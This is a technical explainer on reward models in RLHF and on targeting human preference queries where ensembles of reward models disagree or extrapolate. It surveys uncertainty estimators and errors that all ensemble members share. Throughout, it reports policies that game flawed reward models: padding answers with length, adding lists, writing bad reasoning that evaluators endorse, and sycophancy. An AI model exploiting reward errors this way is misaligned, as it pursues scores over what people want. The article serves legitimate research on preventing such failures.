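# Targeting preference queries where learned reward models disagree or extrapolate

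## What a reward model learns from human comparisons, and where it has to guess

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives numerical scores to responses or behaviors. It learns from people's answers to preference comparisons, queries that ask which of two responses is better. Developers of language models rely on reward models because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. Developers then use the scores to train another system, called the policy, which may be a chatbot, game player or simulated robot.

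People can judge only a small fraction of what a policy produces. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained game-playing and simulated-robot agents with human feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environments. The reward model has to generalize to the rest, and on inputs unlike any that people compared, its score amounts to a guess. Targeted preference querying tries to collect human judgments where those guesses are least reliable. Researchers estimate where reward models disagree or extrapolate, generate comparisons there, choose some to send to people, retrain on the answers and check whether the reward model has improved.

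### The training loop

The wider procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) trace the modern form of RLHF to two groups that in 2011 independently proposed inferring an agent's objective from preferences instead of numerical rewards. The reason for using preferences, according to the survey, is that engineers find reward functions hard to specify and agents exploit loopholes in them.

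The first of RLHF's three steps is collecting comparisons. In the 2017 experiments, contractors compared pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and took three to five seconds on an average pair. They could also mark the clips as equally good or say that they could not compare them. For a language model, the pair is usually two answers to the same prompt.

Next, developers adjust the reward model until its scores predict people's choices. For language models, they often take a pretrained model and replace its final output layer with a small component that outputs one number (Liu, Shi and Sun, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026).

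Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the policy to produce high-scoring responses more often. The objective commonly includes a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the initial model.

Christiano and colleagues ran all three steps at once, so people kept seeing new clips of the current policy. When developers run the steps once and in order, the comparisons come from an earlier policy than the one trained to maximize the score.

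### From choices to scores

Something has to connect a person's choice to a pair of numbers. The usual link is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns a difference in scores into a probability. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of responses A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the formula predicts that a person will choose A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. Training penalizes the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the actual choice, so the penalty is about 0.31 if the person picks A and about 1.31 if the person picks B. Training then raises the score of the chosen option and lowers the other's, and it pushes much harder if the person picks B.

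Under the Bradley–Terry model, scores of 102 and 101 give a 73% chance that a person prefers the first option, the same as scores of 2 and 1. Comparisons therefore determine only the differences between scores, so Christiano and colleagues normalized theirs to average zero. Under the model, the chance of a wrong answer also shrinks toward zero as the gap in scores grows, but people misclick and lose attention even on easy pairs. The researchers therefore assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which caps the predicted probability at 95% however large the gap.

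A reward model's score for a response that nobody has compared depends on the features the model uses. In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of features such as accuracy, politeness and length. Liu and colleagues show that fitting the weights is then a logistic regression (the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome) on the differences between the two compared responses' features. A comparison can inform the weights only along the features in which its two responses differ. If two features always rise and fall together, such comparisons can't show which of them people cared about, however many are collected.

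### Two reward functions that fit the same labels

Suppose people compare answers to factual questions, and in every pair the more accurate answer is also the longer one. The annotators always choose it because it is more accurate. A reward function that scores accuracy would predict every choice in the dataset, but so would one that scores length. The two functions disagree on a new pair, in which a two-line answer gets the facts right and a full-page answer repeats itself and gets the date wrong, because the length function ranks the longer answer higher. A reward model trained on this dataset may learn either function or some blend of them, and we can't tell which from how well it fits the labels.

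The same thing happens in real datasets, though they are less extreme. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found in *A Long Way to Go* that the preferred answer was the longer one in 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of comparisons in three preference datasets. Reward models trained on this modest skew learned to strongly favor longer answers. On WebGPT, a question-answering dataset with human labels and the smallest skew of the three, the correlation between score and length across eight answers to the same question averaged 0.72. Policy training then lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens (word fragments), and only 2% of the gain in reward came from anything other than length.

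Longer answers may hold more information, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge, so a correlation with length does not by itself prove a reward model wrong. The correlation is also hard to remove without losing accuracy. When they balanced the WebGPT comparisons by length, it fell to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy on test comparisons dropped from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance. The correlation has since weakened but not disappeared. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured rank correlations between length and score of 0.27 to 0.37 in three recent open reward models.

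The invented example shows reward misgeneralization without any label noise. The reward model fits its training comparisons but ranks unfamiliar inputs contrary to what people want. Label noise is a different problem, in which the data itself contains errors, such as when a tired annotator picks the worse answer. Every label in the example was right, so double-checking them would have changed nothing. The two problems can compound each other. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) found that noisy preferences made poor generalization worse.

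Reward misgeneralization also differs from goal misgeneralization, in which the reward is correct but the policy pursues the wrong goal. *CoinRun* (2023) defines goal misgeneralization as an agent behaving everywhere as if it were maximizing some other reward, one that coincides with the true reward only in the training environments. In the video game the paper is named after, the player has to reach a coin. An agent that always finds the coin at the right-hand end of the level can learn to run right, and will keep running right after someone moves the coin. New preference comparisons would not necessarily help, because any reward model would already be correct. In reward misgeneralization, the reward model itself is wrong, so a policy that does exactly what its training rewards will still behave badly.

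### Whether more of the same data helps

In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) argue that a larger dataset often will not separate the effect of length from that of accuracy. They study direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. For the simple policies in their proof, DPO reduces to logistic regression on feature differences, which is also how a linear reward model is fitted, so the argument bears on reward models too. They call a feature spurious if it correlates with people's choices in the training data but does not affect how good a response is. Training puts weight on such a feature if winning responses have more of it on average, or if it is correlated with a feature that does matter. Both conditions depend on the distribution the comparisons come from,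 so collecting more comparisons from that distribution does not change them.

The theorem holds "generically", meaning outside special cases where its terms cancel. In one such case, every choice follows the Bradley–Terry formula, accuracy alone sets the odds, and length and accuracy are not perfectly correlated. Unlimited data would then bring the weight on length down to zero, because logistic regression recovers the true weights when its assumptions hold. Liu and colleagues give reasons to doubt that these assumptions hold for human feedback, including that annotators differ in expertise, attention and values.

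The experiments support the pessimistic reading, at least on a small scale. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a blog post about the same work, describes a neural network trained on comparisons with a spurious correlation and tested on data where the correlation was reversed. Increasing the training set from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs left accuracy near 25%. Making a quarter of the training set ties, which are pairs of nearly equal quality that differ in spurious features and have randomly assigned winners, raised accuracy to about 70% once the set reached 32,000 pairs.

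### How policy training finds the errors

A reward model's errors on a few odd responses can do harm because policy training can lead the policy to produce those responses. Training searches for whatever scores highest, and a response can score highest because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Liu and colleagues point out that the gap between a response's learned score and its true utility can be small on average over the labeled comparisons and still be large for the responses that optimization selects.

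Overoptimization happens when training goes so far that the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the underlying mismatch a reward-model generalization gap, the difference between how well the model predicts preferences on its training distribution and how well it predicts them on the optimized policy's outputs. Accuracy on held-out comparisons from the original dataset measures only the first of these. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* reports experiments in which learned rewards looked close to the true ones on training data. Policy training then pushed the agents onto inputs where the reward models gave falsely high scores, and the agents ended with high learned reward but poor true reward.

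Christiano and colleagues saw the same thing when they collected comparisons only at the start of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played the same volley over and over. The reward model had learned only part of the task from the early clips, and the agent maximized that part. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the policy trains.

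### Doubt that more labels can remove, and doubt that they cannot

Whether a new label helps depends on why the reward model's prediction is uncertain. Suppose two short poems about autumn are equally well made, but only one rhymes, and half of readers prefer it. A reward model that predicts 50% is correct, and another hundred answers will leave it at 50%. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or real division in human answers, and more labels do not remove it. For the two-line correct answer and the page-long wrong one, a reward model that blends length and accuracy may also predict about 50%, but only because length and accuracy never favored different answers in a training comparison. A few dozen such comparisons would change the prediction a lot. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing data.

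The Bradley–Terry probability is the same in both cases, so a rule that sent people every pair predicted near 50% would waste many of its queries on poems. Which kind of doubt applies also depends on the information the reward model is given. PRISM, a dataset that Liu and colleagues use as a running example, contains feedback from 1,500 participants in 75 countries, along with information about who they are. A reward model that takes the annotator into account can predict some disagreements that a model of the average person would treat as noise.

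### Disagreement and extrapolation

Researchers commonly estimate epistemic uncertainty by training an ensemble of reward models on the same task and measuring the spread of their predictions. If one model has learned to reward length and another accuracy, they will disagree about the page-long wrong answer, and that disagreement is a reason to ask a human to compare the pair. If every model has learned to reward length, they will all rank the wrong answer first, and the ensemble won't flag the pair. The pair is still risky because it lies outside the training comparisons. Scoring inputs like these is extrapolation, which can happen whether or not the models disagree.

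Reward models sometimes extrapolate well. *Generalization Analogies* (2023) tested reward models built on the language model LLaMA across 69 shifts between training and test data and found that they generalized well across the extreme ones. This was partly because they tended to give higher scores to low-perplexity responses, meaning text that a language model can easily predict. That tendency happened to help on many tasks but led to errors on shifts designed to probe for specific failures. Several techniques that beat a fine-tuning baseline still performed at or near chance on 6 of 15 shifts. Researchers can therefore use distance from the training data to find where a reward model is unchecked, but they need human answers to learn whether it is wrong there.

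### Two things that targeting might achieve

Targeted comparisons might produce the same reward model with fewer labels than random selection would need. That is a gain in label efficiency, the performance reached for a given number of human labels. They might instead produce a reward model that is right where one trained on randomly selected comparisons would be wrong, because they include pairs that the ordinary source rarely supplies. No affordable amount of random labeling from that source would close this gap.

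Adding ties to the training data changed how the network behaved when the correlation reversed, which adding more ordinary data had not done. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) then examines which ties to add. Its selection rules reduced reliance on spurious features about as much as uniform selection did, with fewer ties. This reduces only the number of training examples, not the amount of human labeling, because the ties come from automatic edits of existing responses and are assigned random winners.

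None of this establishes what happens when people answer queries chosen for disagreement or extrapolation. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons by ensemble disagreement and found that this impaired performance on some tasks. In the example of length and accuracy, the result depends on whether the candidates include a comparison between a short correct answer and a long wrong one, and whether the selection rule picks it.

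## Measuring how far reward models disagree

Targeting queries requires a score for each candidate comparison that increases with how much a reward model could learn from the answer. The usual score is the spread of predictions across an ensemble of reward models. Methods for computing such scores are called uncertainty estimators, and they differ in how they vary the reward model and how much compute they need.

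### What the spread measures

Suppose an ensemble has two members, and both predict a 50% chance that a person will prefer the first of two responses. In another ensemble, one member predicts 10% and the other 90%. The average prediction is 50% in both ensembles, but only the 10% and 90% predictions disagree. A standard formula splits the variance of a person's answer accordingly. Let Y be 1 if the person picks the first response and 0 otherwise, and let θ stand for one member's parameters:

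Var(Y) = Var_θ[E(Y | θ)] + E_θ[Var(Y | θ)]

Var_θ[E(Y | θ)] is the variance of the members' predictions and estimates epistemic uncertainty. E_θ[Var(Y | θ)] is the average of p(1 − p), where p is a member's prediction, and estimates aleatoric uncertainty. When both members predict 50%, the epistemic part is 0 and the aleatoric part is 0.25. When one predicts 10% and the other 90%, the epistemic part is 0.16 and the aleatoric part is 0.09. More labels could reduce the epistemic part.

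Some reward models output a variance along with each score, but this variance is different from disagreement between models. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of uncertainty in language models, treats such a variance as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty because it reflects ambiguity in the human data. The survey associates epistemic uncertainty with a distribution over the reward model's weights.

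Researchers also have to choose whether to measure the spread of raw scores or of predicted choice probabilities. Comparisons fix only the differences between scores, so two members can predict the same choices and still score every response several points apart. The spread of raw scores would then be large even though the members agree. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of estimators, therefore uses a training penalty that centers each member's scores on zero. Taking the variance of the predicted choice probability also removes the problem, but this variance tends to be larger for pairs with close scores. Moving the gap between two scores by half a point either way shifts the probability between 38% and 62% if the gap is zero, but only between 92% and 97% if the gap is three.

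### Separately fine-tuned models

The most direct way to measure disagreement is to train the whole reward model several times and compare the predictions. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) built an ensemble from copies of one pretrained language model, gave each copy its own randomly initialized scoring layer, and fine-tuned every layer. They also bootstrapped the data, so that for each member, every comparison had an even chance of counting double or not at all. If a prediction depends on a few training comparisons, the members that never trained on them are likely to predict something different, which increases the spread of predictions.

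An ensemble of ten reward models takes about ten times the computing of one, both in training and in scoring responses, so these ensembles tend to be small. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) uses three bootstrapped copies of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for both the reward and the uncertainty signal. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) takes less computing because it keeps a single copy of the language model and trains a small set of added weights for each member.

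The spread covers only the reward functions that fine-tuning reaches from one starting model when the final layer and the data sample vary. Other reward functions may fit the labels equally well but lie too far from that model for any ensemble member to learn.

### The 2022 test of ensemble spread

A person's single answer to a comparison doesn't show the probability behind it, so it is hard to tell whether an ensemble's spread is large where its errors are large. Gleave and Irving got around this with a simulated labeler. They trained a reward model on a full dataset of human comparisons between summaries, mostly of Reddit posts, and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They then drew answers from those probabilities and trained ensembles on a subset of the data labeled with these answers.

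For each pair, they measured the ensemble's error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its predicted probability and the simulated labeler's, and its spread as the variance of the members' probabilities. They then computed the Spearman rank correlation between spread and error, which is 1 if sorting the pairs by either one gives the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

Gleave and Irving found that the correlation between the ensemble's spread and its error was about 0.25 with three members. It rose to 0.36 with 42, their best result, but even then the spread explained only about 13% of the variation in the error ranking. Larger base models, up to 1.3 billion parameters, helped modestly. Bootstrapping seemed to help a little, but the confidence intervals overlapped. The reward models' average predictions were well calibrated against human labels, so people agreed with answers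 predicted at 70% confidence about 70% of the time. Good average predictions don't show that the spread is informative, though, and using the variance to choose comparisons for labeling did no better than choosing them at random.

They suspected that the ensemble members were too alike because each began as a copy of the same pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs few labels because it stays close to that model, but this would also keep the members from diverging on unfamiliar inputs. They suggested pretraining several smaller models separately, or using networks that generate the weights of thousands of members from random noise.

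The diagnosis is plausible, but Gleave and Irving did not test it by pretraining separate models. Their experiment also covered only summarization, and they acknowledged that random selection may be a strong baseline on such a narrow task. They thought the rule for choosing comparisons was unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Christiano and colleagues had succeeded with a similar rule in simulated robotics and Atari games.

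### Small heads on one frozen language model

Later designs mostly stopped varying the whole network. They pass each response through one language model, take the vector in its last layer (the embedding), and train many small networks, or heads, to turn the embedding into a score. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), the embeddings come from Google's Gemini Nano, whose weights stay fixed during training. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses the same arrangement, with the heads' average score as the final score and their standard deviation as the epistemic uncertainty.

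The language model runs once per response regardless of the number of heads, and only the heads need training. This makes ensembles of twenty or a hundred heads practical, though *ActiveUltraFeedback* does not establish how the number of heads affects which comparisons get chosen.

Here the spread reflects uncertainty about how to combine a fixed set of features into a score, but not uncertainty about the features themselves. If the language model gives a correct proof and a subtly wrong one nearly the same embedding, every head will score them about equally, and the ensemble will show little disagreement even though one proof is wrong.

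Heads trained on the same labels can also end up computing nearly the same function, which would bring back the problem Gleave and Irving suspected. To counter this, *RewardUQ* includes an optional penalty for moving each head's weights far from their own random starting point. Fixed random networks are another remedy.

### Epistemic neural networks and fixed random priors

An epistemic neural network takes an extra input, the epistemic index. The variation in its predictions across indices represents epistemic uncertainty. An ordinary ensemble fits this description if the index selects which member to use.

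*Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) emphasizes joint predictions, which give probabilities for several answers together. Suppose a reward model predicts 50% on each of ten pairs that set a short correct answer against a long wrong one, because it could be rewarding either length or accuracy. A good joint prediction is that people will pick the short answer nearly every time or the long answer nearly every time. For ten pairs of equally good poems, each prediction is also 50%, but the answers are independent, so the chance that a reader picks the first poem in all ten is 1 in 1,024. Only the joint prediction distinguishes the two cases and shows that one answer about length and accuracy would settle the other nine.

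Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, built a large version at Google DeepMind on a Gemma language model with nine billion parameters. Its parts are:

- a main head, which gives the ordinary score at index 0
- 100 prior networks with two hidden layers of 256 units, which have random weights that never change
- 100 differential networks with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, which do train

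The reward model takes an index from 1 to 100 and adds the outputs of the prior network and the differential network with that index. After each batch of 64 comparisons, training first updates the main head and the language model, then updates each differential network separately with the language model frozen. The additions increase the parameter count by well under 5%.

The prior networks keep the members' scores different where there are no labels. Each of the 100 members scores responses partly by its own random function. Where people have compared similar responses, each differential network learns to correct for its own prior, so the sums converge on scores that fit those comparisons. Elsewhere, the differential networks aren't trained to correct for their priors, so the sums continue to differ. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026)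 uses fixed priors in a reward model built on a vision-language model. It gives the same rationale, that each head learns a correction on top of a different function, which discourages heads from becoming identical.

How much the ensemble members disagree in unlabeled regions depends partly on the scale of their random prior functions, which the developer chooses. In *Epistemic Neural Networks*, this prior scale is one of the settings for ensembles with prior functions. The disagreement is useful for ranking pairs, but its absolute size is harder to interpret.

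Asghari and colleagues asked for the sentiment of a sentence and sampled sixteen responses. Before the reward heads had trained on any labels, the pair with the lowest variance across the 100 members was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral". The highest-variance pair was a sensible one to query, but with untrained heads the variance must have come from differences between the embeddings. It therefore measured how differently the language model represents two responses and carried no information about what people want.

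In simulation, the design needed less than a tenth as many labels as a conventional baseline, though other changes to the training procedure also contributed to the reduction. The ensemble members still share one language model, and Asghari and colleagues list modeling uncertainty deeper in the reward model as future work.

### A Bayesian last layer

With a single linear head, an ensemble is unnecessary, because a formula gives the spread directly. A Bayesian linear head starts from a bell-shaped distribution over the head's weights and narrows it as comparisons come in. The Laplace approximation replaces the exact result with another bell curve centered on the best-fitting weights. In the version that *RewardUQ* tests, the uncertainty for an embedding z is

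u(z) = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H = Σ(z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI

The sum runs over the training comparisons, z⁺ and z⁻ are the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets how strongly the starting distribution holds the weights near zero.

The same formula gives the uncertainty of a comparison if z is the difference between the two answers' embeddings. Suppose the embedding has only two features, length and accuracy, λ is 1, and in each of 100 training comparisons the chosen answer is one unit longer and one unit more accurate. For a new pair that differs in the same way, the uncertainty is about 0.10. For a pair in which one answer is one unit longer and the other is one unit more accurate, it is 1.41. Another 1,000 comparisons of the first kind would leave it at 1.41, but ten of the second kind would reduce it to 0.31.

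The full Laplace formula gives more weight to comparisons whose outcome the reward model predicts with less confidence. Those weights change whenever the head changes, so every new label would require recomputing the whole sum. *RewardUQ* follows earlier work in leaving them out, so each update takes less compute, but the spread then depends only on which pairs people compared, not on their answers. Even if people's answers in some region keep contradicting the reward model, the uncertainty there still shrinks with every label. A linear head also has the same blind spot as any method with frozen features.

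### Filtering in a small subspace

In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) keep a distribution over the weights of an entire small network. Their method, PreferenceEKF, uses an extended Kalman filter, an algorithm from robotics and signal processing, to maintain an estimate of the weights and its uncertainty. It updates both each time a person answers a comparison.

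The filter has to store how the uncertainty in each weight relates to the uncertainty in every other weight. For a network with 5,000 weights, this takes a table of 25 million entries. Zhou and Biyik therefore let the weights vary only along 200 directions, which cuts the table to 40,000 entries. To find these directions, they train the network briefly on a small initial dataset, record the weights at each step, and take the main directions in which the weights moved. Random directions also work if there are enough of them. After each answer, the filter updates the distribution over the 200 directions, and researchers can draw any number of reward models from it.

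In 12 simulated control tasks, with 60 comparisons per task and answers generated from the tasks' true rewards, PreferenceEKF predicted held-out answers as well as or better than a five-member ensemble, dropout and two other Bayesian methods. It trained about five times faster than the ensemble, mainly because it learns from only the newest answer while the others retrain on all the answers. Its advantage in predicting answers remained when every method used five reward models.

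These results come from networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, and Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether the approach works at the scale of language-model reward models. The filter also keeps a single bell curve, so it can't represent two very different reward functions that both fit the answers well. Zhou and Biyik connect this limit to groups of annotators with conflicting preferences, and none of the methods predicted answers from crowdsourced annotators well. The spread leaves out any reward function outside the 200 directions.

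### What RewardUQ found when it compared estimators

Most studies pick one estimator and report how the downstream system performs, which makes it hard to know how much the estimator contributed. *RewardUQ* evaluates the estimates themselves, for four methods:

| Method | What varies | What trains | Largest base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head ensemble | 20 small heads | the heads | 32 billion parameters |
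| LoRA ensemble | 8 sets of added weights | the added weights, in all layers | 4 billion |
| Dropout | 20 random masks that switch off parts of the last layer | one policy, trained with DPO | 4 billion |
| Bayesian linear head | weights drawn from a distribution | one linear head | 32 billion |

The dropout method computes its scores from how much DPO training raised the probability of a response.

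The researchers started each method either from generic Qwen3 language models or from Skywork reward models, which are Qwen3 models fine-tuned on about 26 million preference pairs. They trained on three preference datasets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons and tested on RewardBench, a benchmark that covers chat, safety and reasoning.

Each estimator gives a response an interval, its score plus or minus a multiple of the spread. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap. The ranking score rewards confident correct predictions (CT, as a share of all test pairs) and penalizes confident wrong ones (CF). If w is the share of pairs that the reward model ranks correctly, the version that *RewardUQ* uses is

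CT / (w + 0.2(1 − w)) − CF / ((1 − w) + 0.2w)

Suppose a reward model ranks 80 of 100 pairs correctly and is confident on 60 of those 80 and on 4 of the 20 it gets wrong. Its score is 0.60/0.84 − 0.04/0.36, or about 0.60. If it gave no uncertainty estimates, every prediction would count as confident and the score would fall to about 0.40. That 0.40 comes entirely from accuracy, so a higher ranking score does not by itself show that a model estimates uncertainty better.

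The Bayesian linear head scored best in most settings but fell behind the head ensemble on UltraFeedback, the smallest dataset. The base model's size and starting weights mattered most. Methods that freeze the language model did much better when they started from the Skywork reward models. When they started from generic Qwen3 models, they did worse than the LoRA ensemble and dropout, which adjust the language model's internal features and depend less on the initial ones. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attributed to overconfidence. Most methods were reasonably calibrated, although the head ensemble's bounds became much worse with the generic 32-billion-parameter model.

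*RewardUQ* concludes that most earlier work could have done better with other design choices, especially by starting from a model already tuned for reward modeling. This applies most clearly to studies that put heads on a frozen generic model, where a weak result may be due more to the embeddings than to the heads. It explains Gleave and Irving's result less well, because they fine-tuned every layer, and full fine-tuning was the approach least sensitive to the starting model.

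The advice also assumes that a suitable reward model already exists. Skywork's 26 million pairs are more than 400 times the size of UltraFeedback's training set, and a team collecting the first comparisons for a new kind of task may have nothing similar. *RewardUQ* also leaves out downstream training by design, so it doesn't test whether a better ranking score leads to better choices of what to label.

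### What has changed since 2022

Large ensembles now need far fewer parameters. Gleave and Irving's best result took 42 fully fine-tuned models, while Asghari and colleagues run 100 members by adding a few percent more parameters. Fixed priors also directly address the worry that members are too alike, at least in the heads. *RewardUQ* gives researchers a common way to compare estimators.

The evidence that spread tracks error has improved less. Asghari and colleagues judge their design by how often simulated labelers prefer the resulting policy's responses, and do not report a correlation between spread and error as Gleave and Irving did in 2022. *RewardUQ* counts confident mistakes, a related measure, but its score also depends on accuracy. *Pessimism's Paradox* still relies on an ensemble of three fine-tuned members, the size at which Gleave and Irving measured a correlation of 0.25. We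 don't know whether a head ensemble with fixed priors would achieve a correlation above 0.36 on their test.

### Checking an estimator before relying on it

A team can run most of these checks on its own data before paying for targeted labels. It needs two sets of comparisons held out from training, one from the same source as the training data and one deliberately different. Gleave and Irving trained on summaries of Reddit posts and used 2,284 comparisons between summaries of news articles as their second set.

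The team should start with calibration, sorting the predictions into bins, such as 60% to 70%, and comparing the average prediction in each bin with how often people chose that response. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. Because a 70% chance that A beats B is also a 30% chance that B beats A, *RewardUQ* includes every pair in both orders. It then checks the bounds in a similar way, with a penalty whenever people choose a response more often than the upper bound. An estimator can pass this check by giving every prediction very wide bounds, so the team should also count how many predictions are confident.

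The next check is whether the spread predicts errors. If several people have answered each comparison, the share who chose each response gives a rough target, and the team can compute the rank correlation between the spread and the ensemble's distance from that target. With one answer per pair, the errors are noisier, because a perfect prediction of 50% still looks wrong half the time. Measuring error over groups of pairs then helps. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) ranks test items by estimated uncertainty and measures the error on the more certain half. A simulated labeler removes the noise, but the check then shows only whether the spread tracks the ensemble's distance from that labeler, which may differ from people on the same pairs as the ensemble does.

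The spread should also predict errors better than a simpler signal, how close the average prediction is to 50%. Otherwise a single reward model could supply the same information. There is no agreed threshold for how strongly spread should correlate with error, but correlations of up to 0.36 did not help Gleave and Irving choose better comparisons.

The team should then repeat the whole procedure on the shifted set, since targeting relies on the estimator mostly for unfamiliar inputs. If the correlation holds only on familiar comparisons, the estimator is of little use for targeting. Someone should also read the shifted pairs with small spread and large error, because the spread doesn't reveal those errors.

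## Finding errors that all the models share

Disagreement within an ensemble cannot reveal a comparison that every member gets wrong in the same way. Members trained on the same comparisons often learn to rely on the same easy feature, even if they start from different random weights. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) attributes this to the tendency of neural-network training to find simple functions. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) argues that reward models also inherit biases about values from the language model they are built on.

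### What the spread leaves out

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each member's error into a part c that all members share and a part u that belongs to that member alone. If the parts are independent and there are J members, then

Variance of the error in the average score = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

Expected disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) × Var(u)

The shared error c does not appear in the second formula. Suppose five members share no error and their individual errors have a variance of 1. Their disagreement is 0.8, but their average has an error variance of only 0.2 because most of the error cancels. If the whole error is shared and has a variance of 1, the disagreement is 0 and the error variance of the average is still 1. Choosing queries by disagreement would therefore send human labelers to the first case, where the average is more accurate.

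More careful analysis of an ensemble's scores would not reveal an error that all its members share. Suppose every member adds one point for a bulleted list, although lists don't make the answers any better. The members would produce exactly the same scores if people really did value a list at one point. Afrin and Shihab prove in general that an ensemble's scores cannot separate shared error from true quality without an outside judgment or extra assumptions. People therefore have to judge some comparisons on which the members agree.

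Afrin and Shihab also estimated how much error real models share. They found that a panel of four learned judges was equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. If all four have equal error variance, this corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.56 between their errors. Afrin and Shihab had no true quality scores, so they used another learned judge as the reference. Independent noise in that judge looks like an error common to the whole panel, so the real figure could be higher than 1.5. It could also be lower, because errors that the extra judge shares with the panel would go uncounted.

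### Same test accuracy, different choices

Gleave and Irving had suspected that their ensemble members were too alike because they all came from one pretrained model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) varied the pretraining too. They pretrained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. For each task, they then fine-tuned every pretrained model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

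On held-out data from the training distribution, the 25 models performed almost equally well. At the largest size, their accuracy averaged 71.4% on summaries of Reddit posts and 69.2% on helpful dialogue, with standard deviations below one percentage point.

The reward models diverged when used to choose or train on new responses. In best-of-n selection, a policy generates n responses and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. With 16 responses, two reward models from different pretraining seeds picked different winners more than half the time, at every model size and on both tasks. Reward models that shared a pretraining seed with the one that chose the winner also rated it much higher than models from other pretraining seeds did. An ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning seed will therefore tend to understate the risk of shared errors.

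Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement. The average rank correlation between pairs of reward models scoring the policy's summaries fell during training, especially when the penalty for moving away from the initial policy was weak. The correlation was lower throughout training for pairs with different pretraining seeds.

The researchers then built ensembles of five reward models. For summarization with best-of-n selection and the largest reward models, the chosen summaries beat those of the initial policy 90% of the time when the members had different pretraining seeds, 87.3% when only the fine-tuning seeds differed, and 85.3% for the average single reward model. A larger T5 reward model trained on the same preference data judged these comparisons, so it may have had some of the same errors. When the researchers instead used PaLM 2 as the judge, a general language model that had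 not trained on that data, they found more overoptimization during reinforcement learning.

These results support Gleave and Irving's suspicion about diversity. They don't show whether separately pretrained ensemble members would have selected better comparisons to label, because Eisenstein and colleagues used their ensembles only to score responses.

### Errors that ensembles kept

Even the separately pretrained ensembles did not remove every error. Eisenstein and colleagues found five ways in which the trained policies had moved far from both the initial policy and the preference data.

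In dialogue, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the labeled data used a list format. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's responses did. In Reddit summarization, the summaries doubled in length and copied passages twice as long from the posts. People had slightly preferred longer summaries in the labeled data, and training greatly amplified that preference. In a third task, which rewarded summaries for being consistent with their source documents, the policy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which left less to get wrong.

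Eisenstein and colleagues say that all the members scored these changes as improvements. The evidence is less uniform for lists than for the other features, because policies trained against three of the five individual members reached a list rate of about 50%. The members may have disagreed somewhat about lists, even though averaging their scores did not stop the policy from using them.

Eisenstein and colleagues argue that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the decision boundary, where two options are hard to separate, but underestimate it far from the training data, where every member can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They suspect that dropout and epistemic neural networks have the same weakness. They did not test fixed random priors, which Asghari and colleagues use. Such priors might do better, but only if the language model's embedding places unfamiliar responses far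 from the training data.

Later work found the same problem with other kinds of evaluator. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on math problems with rewards from several language models that judged its solutions. Progress was smoother than with one evaluator, but accuracy still collapsed late in training while the reward kept rising. The policy had found templates of bad reasoning that most of the evaluators endorsed. Reward models released by different teams also share errors. *One Bias After Another* found sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user), overconfidence, a bias toward the writing style of particular language models, and sensitivity to the order of answers in five strong reward models.

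### Distance from the labeled data

A different signal comes from asking how far a response lies from anything people have judged. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, compute it from a single reward model. Let x be the embedding of a labeled response and x′ that of a new one. Then

distance(x′) = √(x′ᵀV⁻¹x′), where V = λI + Σ xxᵀ

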